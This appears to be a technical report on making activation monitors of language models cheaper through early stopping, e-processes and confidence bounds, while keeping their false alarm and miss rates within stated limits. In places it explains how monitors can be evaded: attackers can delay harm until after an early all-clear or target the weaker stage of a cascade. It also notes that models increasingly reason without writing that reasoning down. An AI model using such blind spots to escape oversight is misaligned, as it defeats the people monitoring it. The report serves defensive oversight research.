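# Early stopping and confidence bounds for cheaper monitoring of AI model internals

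## What a monitor of model internals does and what it could stop doing

An activation monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes internally and uses them to decide whether to raise an alarm, pass the case on for a closer look, or do nothing. Developers of large language models use such monitors to catch misuse (such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack), deception by the model itself, and ordinary failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work informed the monitors Google now runs against cyber misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation monitoring at the bottom of a stack, below an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

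Reading a model's internals can take almost no compute or far more than running the model itself. This report is about whether a monitor can save compute by stopping once it has enough evidence, without raising more false alarms or missing more harm than its operators promised.

The alternative to monitoring internals is to read what the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

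### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which it recomputes layer after layer until it produces the next token. The intermediate lists are called activations. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token at each layer. Recording activations is trivial, as Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause*, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

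The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe's weights were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 with a constant of −1.0. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the score is 0.62. If the alarm threshold is 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm. If a later token gives 1.5, 0.4 and 2.5, the sum is 2.7, the score is 0.94, and the monitor raises an alarm. Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers. Researchers train a probe by running the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting the weights until the scores separate the two.

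A monitor that scores every token in a long text needs a way to combine the scores. When Kramár and colleagues averaged a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt, the probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the scores of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed those of a few bad ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had proposed taking the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. In the Gemini tests, that kind of scoring missed under 2% of the hidden attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the plain average. Taking the highest of many scores catches brief signals, but it also gives harmless text many chances to cross the alarm threshold.

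Probes are attractive because the model has already computed the activations they read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a millionth of the computation needed for a medium-sized language model to judge the same text, with similar overall accuracy.

### Costlier readings

A probe tests for one thing that somebody chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is less restricted. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of "features", some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature represents. Features can also be misleading about what causes the model's behaviour. Munigety found features in GPT-2 small that fired for particular names, yet deleting fifteen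 of them at once left the model correct on 98% of test prompts. Such features can still be useful for monitoring, because an alarm needs only a dependable sign of trouble, but they are not enough for an investigator who wants to know why the model did something.

Researchers test whether some internals cause a behaviour by changing them and running the model again. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then repeat the corrupted run with selected activations copied from the clean one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a fraction, (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted), where each term is the measure of the behaviour in that run. If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run 1 and the patched run 2.5, the patch has recovered half the behaviour. Each fraction takes three runs of the model and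 varies from prompt to prompt, so a typical study averages over a few thousand prompts.

Other methods turn activations into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether a statement is true. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, but they also contain false details. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The researchers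 consider a transcript of about that length the practical limit.

A verifier is a separate model that scores another model's output step by step, without reading its internals. A good one is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of serving it. Verifiers matter here because a stream of their scores poses the same statistical problem as a stream of probe scores, and much of the evidence on early stopping comes from verifiers.

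### Error rates in a run of 50 steps

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user, takes 50 steps to complete a task. A probe scores every step, and the monitor raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold.

The false alarm rate is the share of safe runs on which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that false alarms affect operators per task, while researchers usually validate probes per row of a dataset. A probe that wrongly fires on 5% of safe steps will fire at least once in 40.1% of safe ten-step runs, if its errors at different steps are independent. Over 50 steps, the rate rises to 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). To bring it back down to 5% per 50-step run, the probe could misfire on only about one safe step in a thousand. If the errors cluster in the same few runs, the rate per run is lower,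 and in the extreme case it is still 5%. The rate per step isn't enough to determine the rate per run, so researchers have to measure false alarms over whole runs.

The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs on which the monitor never raises an alarm, and power is one minus the miss rate. A monitor that catches 150 of 200 unsafe runs has a power of 75% and a miss rate of 25%. Neither figure shows when the alarm came. If the agent deletes a database at step 28 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 31, the run still counts as caught. Detection delay (how much of the run passes before a correct alarm) therefore needs to be measured separately.

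Operators choose the threshold using a calibration set of labelled past cases. For the agent, they could take 1,000 runs they know to be safe, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only ten of those scores exceed it. This should give a false alarm rate of about 1% per run if future safe runs resemble the old ones. How strict to be depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and people judge this differently. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are very rare compared with ordinary use. Munigety considered a hypothetical service that drafts customer replies, and assumed that 2% of cases contain errors, each miss costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42. Under those assumptions, a one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate costs a bit more than twice as much as the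 same rise in the false alarm rate.

A monitor with a strict threshold catches fewer unsafe runs. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, then out of a million runs, a monitor with the probe's error rates would catch 43 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

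A cascade is a chain of monitors in which the first checks every run and passes only suspicious ones to a second that uses more compute. The average compute per run is the first monitor's compute plus the share of runs passed on times the second monitor's compute. If the first monitor is a probe that uses 1 unit per run, the second is a reviewer that uses 100, and the probe passes on 5% of runs, the average is 6 units instead of 100. The probe can have a loose threshold because its false alarms only trigger another check. But the reviewer never receives the runs that the probe clears, so the cascade misses at least every unsafe run among them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this, since they need to fool only the weaker monitor.

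### Four things a monitor could stop

A monitor can stop reading a run once the evidence supports an alarm. Suppose the rule is to raise an alarm if any step scores above a threshold, and step 12 of a 50-step run does. The other 38 readings can't cancel the alarm, so the monitor can skip them. This leaves the false alarm rate unchanged if the operators calibrated the threshold on the highest scores of complete runs. The rate rises if they instead calibrated a threshold for the average score over all 50 steps and then apply it to the running average after every step, because each extra check gives a safe run another chance to cross the threshold. Statisticians call this peeking, and anytime-valid methods are designed to allow repeated checks without this increase in false alarms. Raising the alarm sooner is a better reason to stop early than the saving in readings, which is small. If 2% of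 runs trigger an alarm, halfway through on average, skipping the rest saves 1% of all readings.

A monitor could stop reading a run once the run looks safe. Most of the savings are here, since nearly all runs are safe. A monitor that stops after 15 steps that look safe skips 70% of the readings on almost every run. This saves little with a linear probe but a great deal with a verifier or a method that produces text. Stopping early can raise the miss rate, but it can only reduce false alarms, because a monitor that has stopped reading can't raise any. Harm often does come late. Kramár and colleagues built a test set of conversations that start out innocent and turn malicious over several turns. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking code; often the attack becomes detectable only once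 the model starts answering and puts the pieces together. An attacker who learned of a 15-step rule would wait until step 16. The first stage of a cascade makes the same kind of decision whenever it clears a case.

A monitor may repeat a compute-heavy measurement many times on one case. To judge whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of a transcript into text descriptions, and counted the transcript as positive if any of them showed suspicion. Stopping at the first such description would give the same verdict with fewer translations. Stopping after 20 tokens without one would miss more cases, and even 50 tokens may be too few. On one test, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly wrote it, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens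 long. Checking 500 tokens would instead raise the false alarm rate. The 50-token rule already flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

When the verdict depends on an average, as in activation patching, stopping early can make either kind of error more likely, depending on whether the average is too high or too low at that moment. By the simplest bound Asiaee gives, estimating an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests. This holds only if the number of tests is fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover checking every hundred tests and stopping when the result looks good.

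An audit sends a sample of runs to the most careful reviewer available to estimate how often the monitor errs or how often the model misbehaves. The runs the monitor cleared matter most, because nobody else will review them. The audit can stop once the estimate is precise enough. Stopping too soon leaves the operators with a wrong estimate, though it doesn't change the verdict on any particular run. If they use that estimate to set a threshold, the false alarm rate or the miss rate can exceed its promised level on all later traffic. A correct estimate can also become wrong if users or models change, and nobody will find out once the audit has stopped.

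### Stopping the monitor and stopping the model

None of these decisions determines what happens to the agent. As Gao notes, an alarm may halt the run, send it to another monitor or call in a human. The consequences of a mistake differ enormously between these responses, and acceptable alarm rates can differ widely too. In the cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second, and no user noticed, because a first-stage flag leads to another check rather than a refusal. They set the second stage, which can block an answer, to flag only 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations when used alone. After an all-clear, the monitor stops and the agent continues unwatched.

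If the monitor halts a run at step 12, steps 13 to 50 never happen, and the operators may also never learn whether the alarm was right. Error rates measured on complete recorded runs therefore may not apply to a system that intervenes. Gao counted alarms across ten scored attempts at each task, and cautions that the resulting rates do not describe a controller that halts at its first alarm and so prevents the later attempts.

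That study combines activations with thresholds calibrated per task, but has no rule for stopping early. Asiaee has a stopping rule with a guarantee, but it is for laboratory experiments on model internals, not live traffic. Anyone who wants to combine the two in one monitor has to show how many readings, reruns or reviews the rule saves on traffic that is nearly all safe, and whether the guarantee that still holds after stopping early covers false alarms, misses or the accuracy of an estimate.

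## Theory: error guarantees that survive repeated checking

Most statistical guarantees hold only for a sample size fixed in advance and a single look at the result. A monitor that may stop at any step needs a guarantee that holds at every step. Statisticians have worked on such guarantees since the 1940s. The simulations below come from leaderboards and from medical and educational studies, and none involves activations.

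### Why peeking fails

If each check of a safe run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then n independent checks have a 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ chance of at least one. For ten checks this is 40.1%, the figure Gao calculated for ten-step runs. Peeking usually means repeating one test as data accumulate, so the test at step 51 shares 50 of its 51 readings with the test at step 50. Because neighbouring tests mostly agree, the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

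It still climbs a long way. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a comparison of two groups, tested for a difference 100 times as the data came in, and stopped at the first result that was significant at the 5% level. They got false positives in 37.6% of the simulated studies. (A hundred independent checks would have given over 99%.)

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) found much the same with leaderboards, which rank models by their average score on a set of test items. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 items, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the models' ranks at 200 evenly spaced points. Any claim that one model beat another was therefore wrong. Standard intervals, which allow for only one look, produced at least one such error in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test. An anytime-valid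 method did so in 1.6%. With a single planned look, the standard intervals erred in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, so the repeated looks raised the error rate. A six-way tie is an especially hard case, though. When the models' accuracies differed by steps of 0.004, the standard intervals erred in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs.

A test like this will eventually find an effect that isn't there if there is no limit on the number of looks. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. In 1954 the statistician Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Despite these warnings, in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

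### Wald's test with two thresholds

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which is designed to be checked after every observation. It needs two precisely specified hypotheses, here "safe" and "unsafe". After each step, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the readings so far if the run is unsafe, divided by their probability if it is safe. Let α and β be the false alarm and miss rates the operators will accept. The monitor raises an alarm if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, gives an all-clear if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise reads another step.

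Suppose a probe fires on 2% of the steps in safe runs and 20% of the steps in unsafe runs, independently at each step. If the operators set both error rates at 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. The ratio starts at 1. A firing multiplies it by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and a quiet step multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816. Two firings in the first two steps bring the ratio to 100 and trigger an alarm. Three firings within the first 14 steps also trigger an alarm. If the probe stays quiet from the start, the ratio drops below 1/99 at step 23, and the monitor stops with an all-clear.

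These thresholds limit both false alarms and misses. The monitor raises an alarm only when the readings so far are at least 99 times as likely in an unsafe run as in a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all sequences of readings that end in an alarm shows that an alarm is also at least 99 times as likely in an unsafe run as in a safe one. The probability of an alarm in an unsafe run can't exceed 1, so the probability in a safe run can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%. The same argument with safe and unsafe swapped limits the probability of a miss.

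The test's average length is easier to calculate with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. A firing adds 2.303 and a quiet step subtracts 0.203, so the average change per step in an unsafe run is 0.2 × 2.303 − 0.8 × 0.203 = 0.298. The alarm threshold is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 from the start, but a few runs end at the wrong threshold, which lowers the average total change to about 4.5. Dividing by 0.298 gives an average of about 15 steps. In a safe run, the average change per step is −0.153, which gives an average of about 30 steps.

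This calculation assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, but a firing multiplies the ratio by ten, so it usually jumps well past 99. An exact calculation gives an average of about 18 steps for unsafe runs. The average for safe runs stays at about 30, because quiet steps lower the ratio only a little at a time.

A fixed-size test with the same error limits has to read 55 steps of every run and flag the run if the probe fires at least five times. It raises false alarms on 0.5% of safe runs and misses 0.9% of unsafe ones. The SPRT's actual error rates are almost identical, but stopping early saves about 45% of the readings on safe runs and two-thirds on unsafe ones. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

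The average is 30 steps, but decisions on safe runs cluster at a few points. About 63% of safe runs get their all-clear at step 23, when the probe has never fired. Another 23% get it at step 35, after one firing, and 8% at step 48, after two. The 1% guarantees assume that the test can run until it reaches a decision. If the agent finishes its task after 50 steps, about 5% of safe runs and 3% of unsafe runs are still undecided. Treating these runs as safe raises the miss rate to about 4%, and treating them as unsafe raises the false alarm rate to almost 6%.

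The SPRT can also fail badly if the probe fires less often in unsafe runs than the operators expected. If it fires on 8% of steps instead of 20%, the ratio has no tendency to move either way, and the test ends in an all-clear about half the time.

### E-values and the alarm threshold 1/α

In a safe run, the expected multiplier at each step of the example is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. The likelihood ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the run is unsafe, at odds that are fair if the run is safe. The gambler may get lucky for a while but can't expect to make money. If the run is unsafe, the odds favor the gambler and the money tends to grow.

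E-values generalise this. An e-value is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose value is an e-value whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the evidence so far. The gambler's money is an e-process because no rule for when to stop playing makes a fair game profitable on average.

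The alarm threshold follows in a few lines. Let the monitor watch an e-process against "safe" and stop when it first reaches 1/α, or at the end of the run if it never does. Call the probability of reaching 1/α on a safe run q. The e-process is worth at least 1/α in those cases and at least zero in all others, so its expected value when the monitor stops is at least q/α. That expected value can't exceed one, so q can't exceed α. In symbols,

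P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α if the run is safe.

This result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939. A monitor that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 100 will flag at most 1% of safe runs, however long the runs are and however often anyone checks. The threshold is nearly the same as the SPRT's 99, but Ramdas and colleagues stress that the SPRT commits the tester to a stopping rule in advance. With an e-process, operators can stop because the evidence looks weak or they need the hardware for something else, and the false alarm guarantee still holds.

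*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that, for a likelihood ratio, the average number of steps before an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average evidence per step, also on a log scale. In the example this is 4.6/0.298, or about 15 steps before allowing for overshoot. Because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only about eight steps. The wait is also inversely proportional to the average evidence per step, so a probe that separates safe from unsafe steps more sharply shortens it.

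Ville's inequality usually overstates the false positive rate a little, because real data arrive in jumps that carry the e-process past the threshold, and because the test eventually ends. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure with a 5% limit gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. Staying that far below the limit is safe, but a lower threshold would have caught more true effects.

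The false alarm guarantee of an e-process depends only on how the probe behaves in safe runs. The gambler's odds are still fair in a safe run even if the 20% figure for unsafe runs is completely wrong. However, a bad guess delays the alarm in unsafe runs. If the probe fires on 10% of steps in those runs, the same approximation gives an average of about 97 steps to reach 100 for a gambler who bets on 20%, compared with about 55 for one who bets on 10%.

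Operators who don't know the right figure can split the dollar equally between several gamblers, say for 10%, 20% and 40%, and add up their money. The total is still an e-process. At worst, the gambler with the right guess has to multiply its share by 300 instead of 100. This takes about 19 steps instead of 15 if the true figure is 20%, and about 68 if it is 10%. Khosravi and Huo hedge this way, averaging five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50% of their money on each item. Averaging works even if the gamblers' results depend on one another, whereas multiplying their results would generally require independence.

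### An early all-clear needs its own evidence

If the e-process against "safe" falls to 0.01, this means only that the gambler has lost money. In the example, it would be fine to conclude that the run is probably safe, but in general the gambler may have lost by betting badly. If an attack makes the probe fire less often than usual, a gambler who bets on more firings will lose money on the very runs the monitor needs to catch. Ville's inequality limits how often safe runs trigger an alarm, but it doesn't limit how often unsafe runs lead to a low value.

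To clear a run early with a guaranteed miss rate, the monitor needs a second e-process that measures evidence against the run being unsafe. In the example, this is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. A firing multiplies it by 0.1 and a quiet step by 1.225, so in an unsafe run the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.225 = 1. If the monitor gives an all-clear when this e-process reaches 100, it wrongly clears at most 1% of unsafe runs. If the probe stays quiet throughout, the e-process reaches 100 at step 23, as before.

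Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, present a test of whether an agent will complete a task correctly, and point out that swapping the two hypotheses makes the test control misses instead of false alarms. Clinical researchers face the same issue when they want to abandon a treatment that isn't working. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, recommend testing the hypothesis that the treatment beats the control by a clinically meaningful margin, and stopping when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong. Someone has to choose the margin, just as anyone who wants to clear runs early has to specify how visible an unsafe run would be.

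The example assumes that unsafe runs trigger the probe on 20% of steps from the start. Suppose the operators also want a miss rate of at most 1% against an attacker who behaves perfectly until step 40. Clearing such a run before step 40 is a miss, so the monitor can do it at most 1% of the time. Because the scores up to that point look exactly like those of a safe run, the monitor can also clear at most 1% of safe runs before step 40. This requirement therefore eliminates nearly all of the computation saved by clearing runs early.

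No better probe or statistic can solve this problem as long as the early readings are indistinguishable. Operators can either assume that harm leaves some early trace or keep reading. An early alarm doesn't need that assumption, because later readings that show no sign of harm don't undo harm that has already produced strong evidence.

### Estimates that hold at every look

Whoever runs an audit or an activation-patching experiment gets an estimate with a margin of error and must decide when the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size, chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by where the words "for all times" go. With ordinary intervals,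 it is true for all times, taken separately, that the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, whereas with a confidence sequence there is a 95% chance that the interval contains the true value for all times.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to being correct with 95% probability at any stopping time, whatever the stopping rule. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rely on this property of confidence sequences to let an evaluator stop asking a new model questions once its average score is clear enough.

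The simplest construction starts from an interval that Wassily Hoeffding derived in 1963. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1, their average is within

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. The interval makes no assumption about how the scores vary between 0 and 1.

To allow a look after every score, Asiaee divides the 5% error budget, α, among all possible looks. The nth look gets 6α/(π²n²), and its interval comes from Hoeffding's formula with that share in place of α. The shares add up to exactly α over an infinite number of looks, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 5%.

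The method is easy to understand, but it divides the budget badly. The first look, at a single score, gets 61% of it, while the thousandth gets an error probability of only 0.00000003.

As a result, the half-width at 1,000 scores is 0.095, more than twice the fixed-sample 0.043. Since precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, reaching 0.043 takes about 5,800 scores.

Someone who needs only ten checks, one after every hundred scores, can give each check a tenth of the allowed error probability and get a half-width of 0.055 at the last one. For checks at any time, Howard and colleagues give tighter formulas that use the overlap between neighbouring samples. The simplest, scaled to scores between 0 and 1, gives a half-width of 0.065 after the same 1,000 scores.

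| Method | Permitted looks | Half-width at 1,000 scores, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's interval | one, planned in advance | 0.043 |
| Equal shares of the error budget | ten, planned in advance | 0.055 |
| Simplest formula of Howard and colleagues | any number | 0.065 |
| Shares of 6α/(π²n²), as in Asiaee | any number | 0.095 |

Howard and colleagues used a more elaborate method to keep the width within twice that of a standard large-sample interval as the sample grew a hundred-thousandfold. Even so, offsetting a doubled width takes four times as much data. Operators who know in advance how many scores they need are better off collecting that many and checking once. A confidence sequence is worth using when they don't know, and when easy cases might let them stop much sooner than a cautious plan would.

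### Betting on the average

Hoeffding's interval has to cover the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, the interval is therefore wide enough for a variance of 1/4, even if the actual scores barely vary. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this by constructing the interval from the gambler's bets.

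The method sets up a separate betting game for every candidate value m of the true mean. In each game, the gambler starts with one dollar, and each score X multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − m). The gambler chooses the stake λ using only earlier scores. A positive stake makes money when the score is above m, and a negative stake makes money when it is below. If m is the true mean, the expected multiplier is one, so the gambler's money is an e-process and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The confidence sequence keeps every candidate whose game has not yet reached $20, so the probability of excluding the true mean is at most 5%, no matter when sampling stops.

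Suppose an activation patch recovers 90% of a behaviour on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across prompts, and we want to rule out averages of 0.85 and 0.95. In the game for 0.85, a gambler who stakes λ = 1/2 multiplies the money by about 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025 per test. A stake of −1/2 does the same in the game for 0.95. To cover both directions, the gambler splits the initial dollar between a positive and a negative stake, so the winning half has to grow 40-fold to reach $20, which takes about 150 tests. Hoeffding's interval needs 738 tests for the same precision if it is checked only once, and the 6α/(π²n²) version needs about 4,200.

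The gambler can stake this much because the scores are steady. If they jumped between 0 and 1, a large stake would often lose half the money or more, so the gambler would have to bet less and would learn more slowly. For one fixed-sample variant by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the interval's half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(2/α)/n) in large samples, where σ is the scores' standard deviation. At the maximum possible σ of 0.5, this is exactly Hoeffding's formula. For a yes-or-no error that occurs in 1% of cases, σ is about 0.1, and the interval is a fifth as wide as Hoeffding's. Audits of safe traffic benefit from this because most reviews find nothing wrong.

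### What anytime validity costs in power

Tests whose error guarantees hold at every look can miss more real effects than tests designed for a fixed schedule. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a clinical trial with 20 evenly spaced looks. Naive repeated tests raised the false positive rate to 13–15%. Among the methods that kept it under control, one designed for the fixed schedule detected a real treatment effect in 86.1% of trials, and an e-process did so in 72.3%. The schedule-based method detected more because it reserves none of its allowed error for looks that never happen. The ranking reversed when they monitored continuously.

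A monitor that reads an agent's activations every tenth step has a fixed schedule, so it may do better with a method designed for fixed schedules. The e-process is the better choice when checks are frequent or their number isn't known in advance. Its power also depends heavily on the choice of bet. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that an e-process tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the real one may have very little power.

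### What the guarantees assume

The threshold of 100 in the probe example depends on the probe firing on exactly 2% of safe steps. If it fires on 4%, the expected multiplier is about 1.18 per step instead of 1. The gambler's money then grows on average even when the run is safe, and the false alarm rate over 50 steps rises to about 4%, four times the 1% that the operators promised. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the threshold 1/α can be used without calibration data only if the e-process is exact, and they estimate both the likelihood ratio and the threshold from labelled runs.

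Dependence between steps can be just as harmful. Suppose the probe still fires on 2% of safe steps, but always three steps in a row, perhaps because a harmless discussion of malware takes three steps. One such burst multiplies the ratio by 1,000. In about 8% of safe runs, a burst starts within the first 12 steps and triggers an alarm.

E-processes and betting require the expected multiplier at each step to be at most one, given everything that has happened so far, but they don't require independence. In the burst example, the second and third firings are nearly certain after the first in a safe run, so a correct likelihood ratio would give them much less weight. But to calculate that ratio, the operators need to know how each score depends on all the earlier ones. A verifier's scores at successive steps are generally not independent, so Sadhuka and colleagues take the ratio of the probabilities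 of the entire sequence of scores.

For estimates, the condition is that the next score has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume this and known limits on the scores, but nothing about the shape of their distribution. Live traffic can violate the condition when users or models change, but auditors can come very close to meeting it by reviewing a fixed batch of recorded runs in random order. The randomness then comes from their shuffling, so it doesn't matter how the runs depend on each other. The mix of runs left in the batch changes slightly as the reviews go on, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust their bets for this, as do Khosravi and Huo. Nobody can shuffle the steps of an agent's run, so a guarantee for reading a run step by step depends on a model of how the scores behave, which a batch audit doesn't need.

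## Theory: how much data rare events, many signals and calibration require

Stopping early saves a lot of data when each observation is strong evidence, as a probe firing is. One safe run is very weak evidence about a harm that occurs in one run in 10,000, so it takes thousands of safe runs to conclude anything about such a harm. No stopping rule can reduce that number. The results in this section are mathematical and apply to probes, verifiers and human reviewers. Most of the examples are calculations rather than measurements.

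### The rule of three

Suppose auditors review n randomly chosen runs and find no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases (29,956 by the exact formula). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If only 1,000 of 30,000 clean runs involved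 cybersecurity, the bound for cybersecurity runs is 3 in 1,000.

No stopping rule helps. Take any rule that declares the harm rate to be below 1 in 10,000 after n clean cases in a row. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the rule is wrong whenever the first n cases are clean. Keeping the chance of this error at 5% or less requires n to be at least 29,956. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) shows more generally that, for small α, the number of observations a valid test needs is at least about ln(1/α) divided by a measure of how much each observation reveals. Here that measure is about p, so α = 5% again gives about 3/p.

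Repeated checking doesn't require extra cases, though. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each case being clean, at odds that are fair if 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful. The gambler turns $1 into $20 after 29,956 clean cases, but the first harmful case would bankrupt them. Auditors who expect a few harmful cases could instead bet that the rate is 1 in 100,000. To reach $20, they would need about 33,300 clean cases, plus another 25,600 for every harmful one.

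An audit can easily fail even when the harm rate is below the bound. In the earlier example of a million runs, the monitor cleared 57 unsafe runs along with about 990,000 safe ones, a rate of 0.58 in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 cleared runs would contain 1.7 unsafe ones on average, and would contain none only 18% of the time.

Bounding the miss rate is harder still, because it requires unsafe runs. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses under 1% of unsafe runs, operators need to test it on 299 of them, and it has to catch every one. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, they would have to review about three million runs to find that many. They could instead test the monitor on attacks that developers have written or collected, but these may not resemble real attacks.

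*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers none of them harmfully has a harm rate of at most 0.57% on such prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1% would give no harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. The benchmark is large enough to detect common harms but much too small to detect rare ones. Its results also don't limit the harm rate in actual use unless there is some reason to think that real prompts are similar. Auditors who draw real runs at random don't have to make this assumption.

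Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide as much evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Laboratories rarely report these success rates.

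### Why Hoeffding's formula is wasteful here

Solving Hoeffding's formula for n gives the sample size needed to estimate an average to within ε, with at most a δ chance of error:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a precision of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 184 million cases, about 6,000 times as many as the rule of three. At 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 cases and the rule of three requires 299. The gap widens at finer precision because Hoeffding's requirement grows with 1/ε², while that of the rule of three grows with 1/p.

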